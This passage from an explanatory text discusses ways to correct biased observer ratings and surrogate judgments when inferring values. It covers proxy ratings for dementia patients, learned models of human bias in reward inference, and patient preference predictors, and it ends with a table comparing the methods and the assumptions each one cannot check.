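Developers can give extra weight to pairs from patients who resemble those who can't answer, for instance in age and stage of illness. This helps if the recorded characteristics explain the difference in bias. Roydhouse and colleagues adjusted for such characteristics and still found a gap of nearly 6 points whose cause nobody could identify. In Engel and colleagues' review, the gap grew with the severity of dementia. Reporting a range would be more honest. If the developer considers any bias from 0 to 2.5 plausible for the patients who can't answer, the average lies between about 5.7 and 6.7, even before allowing for sampling error.

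### Learning the bias itself

Another approach is to learn how people turn their values into behaviour, and then use this to infer their values from what they do. Evans and colleagues wrote specific mistakes into their model of people looking for lunch. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) asked whether software could learn the mistakes from data instead. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people planned routes through a grid. Some were short-sighted, for example, or misjudged their chances of success.

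Behaviour alone can't separate a bias from a preference, so the researchers supplied the rewards for some tasks in one version and an assumption about planning in the other. In the first, the software learned the bias from behaviour on the tasks with known rewards, then applied it to tasks with unknown rewards. In the second, with no known rewards, it began by assuming that people plan almost perfectly, then adjusted its models of both their planning and their rewards to fit their behaviour.

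In Shah and colleagues' 2019 experiments, learning the bias could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But a neural network only approximates planning, and this reduced accuracy by much more than learning the bias improved it. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, software would need some knowledge of human biases as well as data. Networks have improved a great deal since then, so the loss may now be smaller, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that an extra assumption is still needed.

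For observers' ratings, patients who can report on themselves could serve the same purpose as the tasks with known rewards. The software would learn from them how relatives' ratings differ from self-reports, then use this to correct relatives' ratings of patients who can't answer. This is more flexible than adding 0.9 to every rating, but it depends on the same assumption, that relatives misjudge both groups in the same way.

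No learned model of people will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model distorts the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a tiny error in the model can cause an arbitrarily large error in the reward. They also found reasonable conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Tests with simulated and human data supported the theory.

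A small error in correcting for bias can cause either a small or a large error in the inferred value. If software adds 2.9 to the relatives' rating of a quiet day instead of the correct 3, the inferred value is off by only 0.1. But the daughter who found her father calm valued contentment at 8 and sedation at −2. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that he is sedated, and the software assumes she thinks the chance is 2%, it infers that she values sedation at +3. The error is this large because the software infers the value of sedation from a rating that the possibility of sedation barely affected.

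Improving a model of observers is usually worthwhile, but even if the model fits their ratings well on average, the developer needs to check that the ratings contain substantial evidence about each outcome that matters. If they lack such evidence for an outcome, asking about it directly will probably help more than refining the model.

### Predicting what a patient would choose

When a patient can't say which treatment they want, other patients' answers may be a better guide than a relative's. A *patient preference predictor* is an algorithm that uses the stated wishes of similar people to estimate which treatment the patient would want. Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022) mention in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* that the algorithm could also use the patient's medical records and online profile.

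Shalowitz and colleagues found that a simple predictor of this kind, a survey-based rule, was about as accurate as surrogates. Howard and colleagues, who put surrogates' accuracy at 54% to 68%, suggest that a predictor might do better if it also used age and other characteristics related to patients' wishes. Nobody had built and tested such a predictor at the time.

A predictor need not replace the surrogate. Suppose that 75% of similar patients would refuse a treatment, and that a surrogate is right 68% of the time whichever answer is true. If the surrogate says the patient would accept, the probability that the patient would actually refuse is

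$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.32}{0.75 \times 0.32 + 0.25 \times 0.68} \approx 59\%$$

If the surrogate says the patient would refuse, the probability rises to 86%. The surrogate's answer doesn't change the conclusion in this example, but a probability of 59% is a good reason to look for more evidence, such as something the patient once wrote.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a language model further on a patient's own writing and records to predict what they would want. The predictions would then reflect the individual and not just people of the same age and background. The paper argues that this is feasible and desirable, but doesn't report a test of the predictor's accuracy. A test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could ask people who can still answer what they would want,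 hide the answers, and compare how well the predictor, a surrogate and the most common answer match them. Even if the predictor did well, it might not work for people who can't answer.

Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult. Of these, 21 would support using a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate. Many saw it as extra evidence or a starting point. It might also relieve some of the strain on surrogates. In one study the paper cites, a third of surrogates for patients in intensive care developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, and not knowing what the patient wanted seems to be a large part of the burden.

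The other five would not use a predictor because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient rather than what the patient would have chosen, so a more accurate prediction would be irrelevant. Some participants feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the algorithms would be biased against minorities. The fear of bias has a clear statistical basis, since a predictor trained mostly on one group's answers will tend to give that group's answer for everyone.

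Participants also thought that surrogates should decide how to use the prediction, while Howard and colleagues report that patients want their own preferences to determine its use. A predictor can't resolve this disagreement, although it could estimate what the patient would have said about it.

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin raised a different objection in 2018. Courts are reluctant to convict someone on purely statistical evidence, such as the fact that 80% of the people at a concert hadn't paid. He argued that if this reluctance is justified, we should also hesitate to stop a patient's treatment just because 80% of similar patients would refuse it. The objection is weaker if the predictor uses the patient's own words, or if the alternative is a relative's guess, which may itself rest on what people like the patient usually want.

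### The methods compared

Each method below fills one gap in the data with an assumption. The last column lists what a developer would have to establish by other means, such as self-reports from a random sample.

| Method | Bias it corrects | Data it needs | Assumption it cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | Differences in observers' error rates | Several observers' labels for the same cases | Observers err independently and are mostly right |
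| Models of shared factors | Errors that judges make together | Many judges' ratings, with some clue that separates the factor from quality | The factor identified as bias is not part of real quality |
| Distribution of values | None directly; flags options on which raters differ | Pooled comparisons | The chosen form of distribution fits, and agreement means accuracy |
| Individual rater models | Pooling of people with different preferences | Comparisons labelled by rater, and 10 to 30 from each new person | The person's choices reflect the affected person's values |
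| Community weighting of criteria | One evaluator's unusual weighting | Marks on each criterion and overall scores | The community's weighting is right |
| Choosing which teacher to ask | Wasted or uninformative questions | Each teacher's known level of noise | Teachers' mistakes are noise, not bias |
| Paired self-reports | Shared bias in an average | Ratings and self-reports for the same people | Those who can answer resemble those who can't, and self-reports are accurate |
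| Learned bias model | Systematic mistakes of a kind the model can represent | Cases with known values, or a near-rational starting point | The same mistakes occur where values are unknown |
| Patient preference predictor | Surrogates' mistaken predictions | Stated wishes of similar patients, or the patient's own records | The patient resembles the people or the past self in the data |
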